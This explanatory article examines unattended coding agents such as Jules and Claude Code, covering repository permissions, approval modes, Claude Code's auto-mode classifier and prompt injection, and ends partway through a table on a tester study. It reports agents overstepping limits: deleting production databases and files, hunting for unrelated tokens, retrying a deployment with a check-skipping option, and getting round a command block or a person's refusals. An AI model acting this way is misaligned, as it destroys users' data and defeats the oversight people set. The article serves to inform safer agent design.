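# Coding agents that refactor in the background: write access, passing tests and human review

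## How a coding agent refactors a service in the background

A coding agent is a language model that reads the files of a software project, edits them, runs commands, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. A background agent is a coding agent that works without a person watching and returns a finished change. Developers use such agents for refactoring, among other jobs. Refactoring changes the structure of code and should leave its behaviour as it was. For example, a programmer might merge two nearly identical functions or split up a file that has grown too long to follow.

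Google built its agent Jules to work in the background. When the public beta opened in May 2025, *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* (Korevec, 2025) described it as asynchronous, meaning that the developer hands over a task and does something else while Jules works. Google is now winding Jules down. According to TechRadar's *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent*, users have until 11 November 2027 to finish their sessions, after which existing projects become read-only. Developers can still work this way in Antigravity, Google's larger programming platform. In Google's *How agents are reshaping software engineering*, Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, describes starting a refactor, stepping away from the laptop and coming back to "passed tests and a pull request ready for your review". Anthropic's Claude Code can do similar work, though it began as a tool for a developer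 sitting at the keyboard.

### Repositories, pull requests and tests

A repository stores a project's code along with the history of every recorded change. Each recorded change, called a commit, includes the lines removed and added, the author, the time and a short message. Programmers can use this history to return to any earlier version.

Teams mostly avoid editing the main code directly. A programmer works on a branch, a separate line of commits, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the branch's changes to the main code. A colleague reviews the diff, which shows the removed and added lines, and may ask for corrections before merging the changes into the main code. Many teams host their repositories on GitHub. Its competitor GitLab calls a pull request a "merge request".

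A test suite is the project's collection of automatic tests. Each test runs a piece of the code and compares a result with the expected one. For example, a test might check that a price of 100 and a tax rate of 20% give a total of 120. In continuous integration (CI), a server automatically builds and tests each proposed change, so a reviewer who opens a pull request can see at once whether the tests passed.

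A service is a program that runs continuously on a company's servers and answers requests. Edits to the repository don't affect the running service until the release, when a person or an automatic rule puts the new version into operation.

### Read, edit, run, repeat

A language model only produces text, so a second program, the harness, carries out its actions. The computer maker Oxide (2026) describes the harness as running on an ordinary processor and exchanging messages with the model over the network. When the model requests a tool call, such as opening a file or running a command, the harness executes it and sends back the result. The model processes the result and requests the next call.

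Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code's loop as three phases that blend together in practice: gather context, take action and verify results. When asked to tidy up some functions, the agent searches the repository for every place that uses them, opens those files, rewrites the code and runs the tests. If a test fails, the model reads the error message and edits the code again.

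For ordinary tasks, the model itself decides when the loop stops. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a run ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and the developer gets back something that Claude "believes works". Test results are the main thing in the loop that can contradict that belief, which is why Mohan emphasizes them so heavily. He says agents cannot correct themselves effectively when the test suite takes 45 minutes to run.

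### A billing service with two retry helpers

In an invented example, a company's billing service sends requests over the network to an outside payment provider. The requests sometimes fail, so the service has two small functions, called retry helpers, that repeat a failed request. Different programmers wrote them at different times, and they look much alike.

The first helper handles lookups, such as asking the provider whether an invoice is paid. It repeats the request after any error, because repeating a lookup changes nothing. The second handles charges to a customer's card. It repeats the request only if the provider refused the connection before the request arrived. After any other error, it stops and reports the problem, because the provider may have charged the card even though its reply never arrived.

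A developer tells a coding agent to remove the duplication in the retry code. The agent merges two helpers into one that retries after any error.

| What went wrong | Lookup helper | Charge helper | Merged helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider refused the connection; the request never arrived | repeats | repeats | repeats |
| Connection broke off after the request arrived | repeats | stops and reports | repeats |

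For a charge, the last cell can mean that a customer pays twice. The test suite includes a lookup that fails once and then succeeds, and a charge for which the provider refuses the first connection and accepts the second attempt. The merged helper gives the expected result in both cases, and all tests pass.

### The task in Jules, from request to pull request

Suppose that the developer gives this job to Jules. The mistake is invented; the workflow is the one that Google documents.

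According to Google's *Getting started*, the developer first signs in, connects a GitHub account and chooses whether Jules may work with all repositories or only particular ones. The developer can change this later in GitHub's settings. The developer then picks the billing repository and a starting branch, types the request, and clicks "Give me a plan".

For each task, Jules then copies the repository into a short-lived virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a server. There it installs the libraries the code depends on and can run the tests, according to Google's *Environment setup*. For a simple project, Jules works out the installation from the repository, with hints from a text file named AGENTS.md if there is one. For a complex project, the developer can supply a script. Jules can run several tasks at once, each in its own virtual machine, according to Google's *Managing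 tasks and repos*.

Jules then describes its plan in ordinary language, including the steps and its assumptions, and the developer can question it, ask for changes or approve it. If the developer doesn't respond, a timer eventually approves the plan, "so there is no need to babysit", according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. Since January 2026 a second agent, the Planning Critic, has reviewed the plans that no person has to approve. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) credits it with a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates but gives no base rate, so the number of tasks rescued could be large or small.

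Once the plan is approved, Jules edits the code and lists each completed step in an activity feed, with a small diff and any errors. The developer can send a chat message or pause the task at any time, but Jules does not wait for approval between steps. In the billing case, the feed would show Jules adding the new helper, deleting the two old ones and switching every call to the new name. Jules also runs the tests and has a critic agent review its work. Google added the critic in August 2025 and describes it in its *Changelog* (2025) as an internal peer reviewer that looks for subtle bugs and missed edge cases.

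When the agent finishes, the developer sees a summary with the changed files, the running time and the number of changed lines, and can open the full diff. The work stays in the virtual machine until the developer publishes it, unless they export it early. Clicking "Publish branch" or "Publish PR", the two options in Google's *Reviewing code changes*, sends it to GitHub, where colleagues can review and merge it like any other pull request. On 1 October 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) searched GitHub for pull requests by Jules and found 35,400, of which developers had merged 27,800.

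Google later automated the start and end of this sequence. Scheduled tasks, introduced in December 2025, let a developer define a recurring chore once, such as a monthly cleanup. Jules then starts at the set time and opens the pull request by itself. According to the copy of Google's notes in Releasebot's *Jules Release Notes* (2026), Jules has also responded to failed CI checks on its own pull requests since February 2026. It receives the error, works out a fix and resubmits, repeating this until the checks pass. A pull request can therefore change after it has gone up for review without anyone touching it. The same update added a setting that records Jules's commits in the developer's name alone.

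### Claude Code on a laptop, in the cloud and from CI

Claude Code runs the same loop wherever it is. What differs is the machine around it and the event that starts it.

On a developer's own machine, the agent runs in the terminal, the window where programmers type commands, and can help with anything a person could do from there. It edits the developer's working files directly, and there is no pull request until someone opens one. The permission mode the developer has chosen determines how many of the agent's steps need approval.

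In the cloud, the arrangement is similar to that of Jules. Oxide describes a setup for companies that run Claude Code sessions on servers they control. A permanent machine receives requests, creates a temporary virtual machine for each session, and deletes it when the session ends. Anything the developer wants to keep has to be copied off the virtual machine before then, for instance as a branch.

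In CI, an event in the repository starts the agent on the server that also runs the tests. According to Willison, the unattended form of Claude Code in October 2025 worked this way, as "a somewhat obscure GitHub Actions workflow" (GitHub Actions is GitHub's CI system). Companies can also build such arrangements themselves with a software kit, documented in Anthropic's *Agent loop*, that lets another program start the loop and set its tools, permissions and cost limits.

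### Four points at which a person can look

People can exercise judgement at four points between the request and the running service. They can read the plan and approve or reject it before the agent edits anything (plan approval). They can approve or refuse each command or edit before it happens (step approval). They can read the finished change before merging it. Finally, they can decide on the release, for instance by trying the new version on a few customers first.

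"Without per-step review" means only that nobody approves the agent's individual steps. In the billing example, nobody watches the agent delete the charge helper, but the developer may have read a plan that mentioned the merge, a colleague may still read the diff, and somebody may still hold back the release.

The other three can also lapse, for different reasons. In Jules, the plan review can lapse when a timer runs out. A team can set up its repository to merge changes automatically once the tests pass. If every merge also triggers a release, whoever merges a change also releases it, perhaps without thinking of it that way. Teams that say they let agents work unattended may therefore differ greatly in how many of the four they have kept.

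An agent working in the background may still need approval for individual steps. TecnoAndroid's *Google Antigravity 2.29* relays a message from the Antigravity team about Remote Agents, which keep running in the cloud after the developer shuts the laptop. The developer can grant any permissions the agent needs from a phone. Conversely, a developer who watches Jules's activity feed can see every step but doesn't approve them.

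### The argument for leaving the agent alone

The appeal of unattended work is clearest when there are thousands of small tasks. The delivery company iFood keeps more than 15,000 repositories, each of which occasionally needs a vulnerable library replaced or its code checked against house rules. *How iFood scales coding agents across 15,000 repositories*, a customer story from OpenAI, which supplies the model, reports that iFood's platform has completed over 25,000 agent runs at an average model cost of four US cents. Even a minute of a developer's time spent approving the steps of a run would cost more than the run itself. Refactoring often also consists of dozens of small, dull edits, which is why it stays undone for years.

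Cheapness alone would not justify leaving an agent to itself. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. The agent's changes are confined.
2. Tests show that behaviour is unchanged.
3. A person reads the result before merging.
4. Whatever goes wrong can be undone.

If these premises hold, having a person approve each step adds delay and very little safety. The first premise deals with harm during the run, because the agent works on a copy in a temporary machine and its output goes to a separate branch. The second and third deal with harm from the code it hands back. The fourth covers anything that still gets through, since the repository keeps the previous version.

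The argument holds as long as no serious fault gets past all of the safeguards and does lasting harm, even if some premises have exceptions. The reviewer may spot a fault that the tests miss, and if both miss it, the team can go back to the old code. By this argument, nobody needed to watch the agent write the merged helper for the billing service. The helper sat on a branch, where it could not charge anyone, and it passed every test. A colleague could read the diff before the merge, and one more commit would restore the two old helpers.

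## Write access: what the agent can change, and what can be undone

Teams that let a coding agent work unsupervised assume that its changes will stay confined and that they can undo whatever goes wrong. Whether they are right depends on what the agent can access. An agent that refactors also runs commands on a machine, which may hold the keys to a database or a cloud account. Developers who connect an agent to GitHub tend to think they are giving it access only to the code.

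### Write access and the rights that come with it

Write access is permission to change a repository's contents by adding commits and creating or deleting branches. With other rights, the agent could do more with the merged retry helper from the billing example.

| Right | What an agent with this right could do in the billing example |
|---|---|
| Write to the repository | Put the merged helper on a branch |
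| Merge | Make the merged helper part of the main code |
| Deploy | Put the merged helper into operation, where it can charge customers |
| Read secrets | Obtain the key that the service uses with the payment provider |
| Run commands on a machine | Start any program there, including one that uses the key |

A secret here is a password, key or token that a program uses to identify itself to another program. Anyone who has the secret can generally use it, and the receiving program can't detect that someone else is using it. An agent that can read the payment key and run commands could therefore charge a card while its code is still on an unmerged branch.

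### GitHub's controls

An outside agent usually connects to GitHub as a GitHub App, an identity for a program rather than a person. According to GitHub, an app has no permissions by default. Its developer chooses which permissions to request, and users see and grant them when they install the app. If the developer later requests more, the app keeps its old permissions until the account's owner approves the new ones.

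GitHub's Contents permission covers Git access, which means downloading the repository and uploading commits. Another permission lets an app open pull requests. GitHub has a separate Workflows permission for the files that define what GitHub Actions runs. This separation makes sense because an agent that could edit those files could switch off the tests meant to check its work.

The agent's access also depends on the kind of token it uses. With a user access token, the app acts on behalf of a person and can do only what both of them are allowed to do, so if the developer can only read a repository, the agent can't write to it either. With an installation access token, access depends only on the app's own permissions.

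Even so, on GitHub an account that can push commits can also merge pull requests, unless a rule on the target branch prevents it. Teams set such rules by making the main branch a protected branch. They can require every change to arrive as a pull request, pass the CI checks and be approved by a certain number of people. They can also block force-pushes, which replace a branch's history instead of adding to it. A separate file lists code owners, the people responsible for particular parts of the repository. GitHub asks them to review changes to those parts, and a team can make their approval compulsory. If the payments group owned the retry code, the merged helper would go for review to someone who may know why charges and lookups differ.

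A new repository has none of these rules until somebody sets them up, and teams often let administrators bypass them. GitHub stops authors from approving their own pull requests, but when an agent opens one under its own identity, the agent is the author. The developer who set the task can then usually give the required approval, so the rule may not bring in a second person as intended.

### What Jules, Claude Code and Mistral's agent ask for

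Jules can push branches and open pull requests in repositories the developer connects. Since October 2025 it can also receive environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts and often include passwords and keys. According to Google's *Use Environment Variables In Jules* (2025), developers store these variables per repository and enable them for a task, and Jules can access them throughout that task. This lets Jules run builds and tests that need to reach other services. How isolated its temporary virtual machine is therefore depends on which keys the developer provides.

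According to Anthropic, Claude Code's GitHub integration relies on three permissions: read and write access to contents, issues and pull requests. Users also grant permissions for other Claude features when they install the app. Anthropic's *Security* (2025), a guide to the same integration, listed Workflows among the permissions requested for planned features, separately from those in use. A user who installed the app in autumn 2025 may therefore have let it edit CI files before any feature needed that access. None of these permissions applies on a developer's own machine, where Claude Code works with the developer's files and logins.

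Vibe Code Web, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, works in a cloud sandbox much as Jules does. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* describes an app that clones repositories, pushes branches and opens pull requests. The app does this with the developer's user access token, so the narrower of the developer's and the app's permissions applies. Mistral reserves the installation token for actions the app takes as itself.

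The three agents get much the same access on GitHub, roughly what a background refactoring needs. They differ more in the machines they run on.

### Why reach exceeds permission scope

Permission scope is what a credential formally permits. Reach is everything the agent can actually change, including through credentials it finds and automation it triggers, so an agent with a narrow permission scope may still be able to change a great deal.

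Developers leave tokens in configuration files, scripts and old notes. An agent has to read files to do its job, and it can read one that contains a token like any other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that ran into a login error partway through a task and, without asking for permission, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work.

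CI also extends the agent's reach, because the CI server runs whatever code is on the branch, including tests and library installation scripts that the agent has just written. Without the Workflows permission, an agent can't change the list of jobs, but it can still change the code those jobs run. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from an outsider's copy of the repository, but not from those that come from a branch inside it, since whoever pushed the branch already had write access. If the billing team's CI server holds the live payment key instead of a test key, the merged helper could charge a real card twice before anyone has opened the pull request.

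Cloud accounts cause a similar problem. Many companies keep a test copy of their service, called staging, alongside the live one, called production. If both are in the same account, a credential for that account works on both, and the agent has to work out from names and identifiers which one it is about to change.

Finally, agents read text that their users did not write, such as documentation, web pages and comments from strangers. A language model receives this material in the same stream of text as the user's request and may mistake a sentence in it for an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent may be able to use its access without having any permissions of their own. By default, the GitHub integration in Anthropic's guide responds only to users with write access, and the guide marks changing this setting as risky. The default keeps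 strangers from starting the agent, but the agent can still read what they have written. Claude Code's auto mode therefore scans incoming material and adds a warning when something looks like an attempt to redirect the agent.

Anthropic reports incidents from its internal log in which agents took destructive actions without an attacker's involvement. Agents deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. When a safety check stopped a deployment, one agent retried with an option that skips the check. Anthropic attributes such actions to overeagerness, in which the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user would not have approved. It lists three other possible causes of dangerous actions: honest mistakes about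 what a command affects, planted instructions, and a model that pursues goals of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see the last of these in practice.

The log doesn't include counts, so nobody outside the company can tell how often this happens. But it shows that this happens at the company that makes the model, where people presumably know how it behaves better than most customers do. The article introduces a classifier that screens such actions before they run.

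### A token in an unrelated file: PocketOS

Four public cases from 2026 show how far an agent's access can extend in practice. An agent that refactors code can get into the same situations, although none of these cases was a pure refactoring and none of the damage came from a merged pull request.

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April its founder, Jer Crane, lost his production database. The next day Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this sequence of events:

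1. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it met a mismatch in its credentials.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. To do so it looked for a token, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
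4. It sent a single delete request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

The volume, which held the live data, was gone in nine seconds. The backups Crane could see were on the same volume, so he was left with a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, the car rental businesses had no record of the people who came to pick up their cars.

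When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That account is plausible, but a model's explanation after the fact is generated text, not a log of what led to the deletion.

Accounts of the recovery differ. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data of recent months. This matches Crane's first post, which he wrote before Railway had found a solution. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both confirmed that Railway restored the data, within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate disaster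 backups offsite and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make that choice obvious. Both may be right, because the narrower tokens he describes only limit where a token works. He mentions none that could manage domains but not delete storage, which is the limit Crane needed.

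A refactoring agent could run into the kind of problem that led Crane's agent to delete a volume, even though refactoring doesn't require deleting one. If the agent in the billing example runs the tests and finds that they cannot log in to their database, it is in much the same position as Crane's agent, with a task to finish, an error in the way, and perhaps a token somewhere in the files.

### A state file, a scratch database and 614 folder links

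Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free programming courses. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a second website to AWS, Amazon's cloud. He describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. The main tool was Terraform, which creates cloud infrastructure from a written description and keeps a state file listing what it has created. Its destroy command deletes everything listed there.

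To save five to ten dollars a month, Grigorev put the new site into the same Terraform project as his course platform, although Claude advised against it. He was working on a new laptop that lacked the state file, so Terraform set out to rebuild everything. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, the plan listed a hundred resources where he had expected five or six. The agent was already creating them, because he had turned permission prompts off. He stopped it and asked it to delete only the new duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file from his previous computer. He didn't notice the agent unpack the archive, which replaced the new state file with the old one. The agent then proposed running the destroy command instead of deleting the remaining duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this made sense and allowed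 it.

The old list described the live course platform. The command deleted the platform's network, servers, automatic snapshots and database, which held two and a half years of students' work. AWS had kept a snapshot that Grigorev could not see, and restored it after 24 hours. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also required the old list to turn up at the wrong moment and a person to approve the command without checking it properly.

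Refactoring can cause this kind of loss more directly. Terraform files are code, often kept in repositories, and programmers tidy them up like any other code. If an agent gives a database a clearer name in one of these files, the diff looks like a harmless rename, but Terraform by default plans to delete the existing database and create a new one.

In the July case, Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database, hosted by the company Supabase, and let it run commands while it reworked some comparison pages. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma needs a scratch database for this comparison and empties it first. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database, so Prisma emptied that instead.

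Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated set of instructions. Two tables were missing from that set and disappeared. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July and adds that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. This is the closest of the four cases to refactoring, because when a refactoring changes how the code stores its data, the tables have to change too, and an agent can hardly test that without a database to work on. The command also sounded safe, since comparing two things does not normally destroy either.

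The September case rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went well. The eleventh involved clearing out an old test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to a different place on the disk. These pointed to the originals. The cleanup followed them and removed about 55,550 files, when it was supposed to remove only about 7,300. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that this took 103 seconds and treats the story as an allegation, which seems right for a deleted post that nobody has confirmed.

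If the story is true, the developer had followed the standard advice to give the agent a copy, but the copy still contained paths to the original. A fresh virtual machine like those Jules uses would have prevented this, since the developer's live folders would not have been on it.

All four reports come from people who lost something and wrote about it, so they don't show how often runs end this way. In each case the agent could access a person's credentials or live files. None of the agents was working on a branch on a throwaway machine, as the argument for unattended work assumes, so the reports don't refute that argument for teams that really have such a setup. They do show that experienced people can believe they have separated an agent from production when they haven't.

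### What can be undone

Git is very good at restoring code, but a merged refactoring is easiest to reverse soon after the merge. Once colleagues have written new code that uses a helper from the refactoring, somebody has to rework that code too.

According to Anthropic, auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the project folder without a further check, partly because developers can review such edits through version control. But Git's history is also stored in files, which can be deleted. In the September case, the deletion reportedly destroyed the store of old versions, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out that a repository on the same disk as the work is not an independent backup. Claude Code has its own undo function, but Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay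 zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes that it covers only changes made with the agent's editing tools, not files the agent deletes or moves through the command line. A copy on GitHub would have saved the work, and when a background agent starts from GitHub, a copy always remains there.

Changes to data are harder to undo than changes to code. Suppose a refactoring removes a column from a database table because the new code no longer uses it. Reverting the commit brings back the old code, which queries a column that no longer exists. The team can restore last night's backup, but this erases every order customers have placed since.

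Some effects happen outside the company, and fixing the code doesn't undo them. The billing team can fix the merged helper in a minute and prevent further double charges. The earlier ones need refunds, and a customer whose account was overdrawn in the meantime may have paid fees that no refund covers. If a token leaks, the team can cancel it and issue a new one, but it can't take back what somebody copied while the old one worked. If an agent commits a token by accident and deletes it in the next commit, the token remains in the Git history for anyone who can read the repository.

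Undoing a fault also requires someone to notice it. Crane and Grigorev noticed within hours because their services stopped working. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended its dashboard's 48-hour grace period to deletions made through its API. That is plenty of time to notice a missing database, but a double charge that happens only when a connection breaks at the wrong moment could go unnoticed for weeks.

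The recoveries are weaker evidence than they look, because Crane and Grigorev both got their data back from copies they had not made and could not see. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API call. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway later said that it keeps disaster backups for every customer, but nobody in the thread explains why they did not help here. Crane's post, by contrast, had millions of views. A team planning its backups should probably assume that a deletion will be permanent, as antjanlaban was told.

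### Faults of permissions or faults of agents?

Many people who looked at these cases blamed the developer, the process or the tool rather than the agent. The Reddit users who discussed the lost files mostly blamed the developer for having no remote copy. Grigorev wrote "This incident was my fault", and told Rootly that the real fault was a process that let Claude reach production at all. Prisma, which makes the tool in the July case, calls such losses tool failures and has redesigned the tool to make them impossible.

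Several points support this view. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April does not mention an agent, and apparently made the same kind of mistake as Crane's agent with the same command. A delay before the deletion took effect would have protected both companies. Better permissions and backups also work whether the cause is an overeager agent, an instruction planted by an attacker or a tired person picking the wrong line. No one can currently promise an agent that never makes such mistakes, but engineers can readily create a token that can't delete storage.

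But the two Railway cases also differ. The customer meant to delete a volume and chose the wrong one, while Crane's agent had a different task. The token in the file had done no harm until then, and a person doing the same routine task would probably have stopped at the error and asked a colleague. Permissions that were too broad for years may have been safe enough in practice because people rarely looked for ways to use them. Agents do so routinely and quickly. Prisma concedes the point about speed when it writes that "Agents just stumble into the pitfalls faster."

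The reply is right about what to repair, but the assumption that an agent's changes are confined holds only if someone has first put the permissions and backups in order. Grigorev teaches Terraform and had not done so. Even afterwards he kept a single cloud account, because separate ones seemed excessive for a person working alone. That is a reasonable choice, but it leaves his agent able to change more than he would recommend for a larger team.

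### A rule in a prompt and a limit in the system

Three of the four developers had prohibited what their agents went on to do. Crane's project rules prohibited destructive commands that nobody had asked for. Grigorev had told Claude not to touch production. The developer in the September case had told the agent to leave the original files alone.

An enforced limit blocks an action that a rule in a prompt only makes less likely. Crane calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing", and argues that the tokens and the programs that carry out the deletion must enforce the limits. An agent told to leave the original files alone can still delete them by mistake if it doesn't recognise them. In the September case, for example, the agent apparently took the junctions for ordinary folders. Running it on a machine without access to the original files would have protected them regardless of how the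 agent interpreted the folders.

GitHub builds such a limit into its Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents in GitHub Actions. By default the agent can only read. To open an issue or post a comment, it has to submit a request, which a separate job with the necessary permission carries out. An agent that has misunderstood its task or come across a planted instruction therefore can't push to the repository directly.

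Enforced limits can also be too narrow. Grigorev told Rootly about a Twitter post in which someone had blocked the usual command for deleting files. OpenAI's agent Codex ran into the block and deleted the files with a small Python program it wrote instead. The story is second-hand, but the weakness exists because there are many ways to delete a file, and whoever writes the filter has to anticipate each of them. Withholding the credential for the production database protects it without anyone having to predict which commands the agent will try.

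A reasonable setup for a refactoring would be a fresh machine, a token that can write only to the one repository, a protected main branch, test keys instead of live ones, and backups that the agent's credentials can't delete. With this setup, none of the four agents could have done the same damage. The agent in the billing example could still have merged the two retry helpers, because rewriting that code was its job, and permissions can't block bad edits to a file while allowing good ones. The developer could have written in the prompt that charges must never be repeated after a broken connection, but only if they already knew that the two helpers differed in this way.

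## Approval of each step: what it catches and what it misses

A person who reviews each edit might catch a bad one that the agent's permissions allow. If the agent in the billing example had to ask before every edit, the developer could refuse the one that makes the service repeat a charge. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began having a second model make most of these decisions. The company argued that many people were approving the agent's requests without really reading them.

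### What a yes or no covers

With step approval, the agent waits for an answer before each command or edit. Plan approval comes earlier, when the person can judge only a description of edits the agent hasn't made yet. With interruption, the agent doesn't ask for approval and continues unless somebody watching stops or redirects it. People who review the finished change see all the edits but not the commands. If the agent deleted a file outside the repository, the diff won't show it.

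A single approval can cover many actions. A developer who approves a command that starts a script approves everything in the script, which the prompt may not display. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a Python setup file. Uninformative prompts were part of the problem in 31 of the 290 user reports analysed in the paper. Claude Code also offers a "don't ask again" option for commands, which creates a standing rule. Nobody then reviews the commands covered by that rule individually.

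A refusal can be just as unclear. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals. Agents often try another route after a refusal, and usually the developer wants them to. But a developer may object to one command or to the whole approach behind it, and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't record which.

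### Claude Code's permission modes

A permission mode determines what Claude Code may do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six:

| Mode | What runs without a question |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands such as moving or copying |
| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that the classifier approves; no edits to the code |
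| Auto | Everything that passes the automatic checks |
| Don't ask | Only what the developer has allowed in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

Manual mode is close to pure step approval. In accept-edits mode, the developer still approves most commands but reads the edits afterwards, as a diff. That makes a large difference for refactoring, which consists mostly of edits. In any mode, developers can also add rules that block particular actions or make the agent ask before taking them.

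On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans, including Pro, Max and Team (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). According to Anthropic's later documentation, sessions opened in the terminal or VS Code with current versions start in auto mode on every plan.

When another program starts Claude Code with nobody at the keyboard, the run begins in Manual mode instead. Claude Code then refuses any action that would need approval, unless a rule or the calling program allows it. To have such a run refactor code, a team therefore has to write rules in advance, let a program decide, or switch to a more permissive mode. None of these options requires a person to approve the steps.

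### How auto mode decides

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it presented the mode as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks at all. Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order:

1. It applies the developer's own rules. Auto mode ignores permissions so broad that they would let the agent run any program.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder, apart from a few protected ones.
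3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action.

The classifier, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, works in two stages. It first makes a quick decision on whether to block an action, and tends to block when unsure. If it decides to block, it reviews the same information again and reasons through it before making a final decision. At both stages it sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and leaves out command results and file contents because they may contain planted instructions.

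The classifier has to check whether the user authorised the specific action, which is narrower than checking whether the action serves the user's goal. A request to "clean up old branches", for instance, doesn't authorise a mass deletion on a shared server. By default the classifier blocks production deployments, force-pushes and merges of pull requests that no human has approved. It allows pushes to any ordinary branch of the repository, including main, although the March version blocked direct pushes to main. Unless the team has protected its main branch, the agent could therefore push the merged helper there without asking anyone for approval.

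When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the person for approval.

In Anthropic's March test, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, but it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, so its miss rate may have changed.

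### How often people say yes

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of inattention. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Anthropic's own classifier, which doesn't get tired, let through 99.6% of the harmless actions in the March test. A user who refuses 3% of prompts may be refusing far more than safety requires, perhaps because the agent is doing something pointless.

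Other evidence does suggest inattention. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, almost half of active users of the terminal version had written standing rules that allow shell commands, many of them broad enough to let the agent run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. When Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they handled prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people are.

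Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that people who review code carefully aren't necessarily careful with approval prompts. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Giving edits less attention at this stage may be sensible, since the diff will show them again later. It makes less sense for commands, whose effects may never appear in the diff.

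Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. The alternative to approval in Claude Code's plan dialog is "No, keep planning", after which the developer tells Claude what to change, so many of these rejections are probably requests for a better plan rather than discoveries of something dangerous. Still, they show that people engage with a plan. It comes once, in ordinary language, when changing it takes almost no effort. Someone who knows the billing service could object to the words "replace both retry helpers with one" before the agent has edited anything.

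### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

To find out how people respond to a dangerous permission prompt, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Auto mode judged the same commands.

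| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

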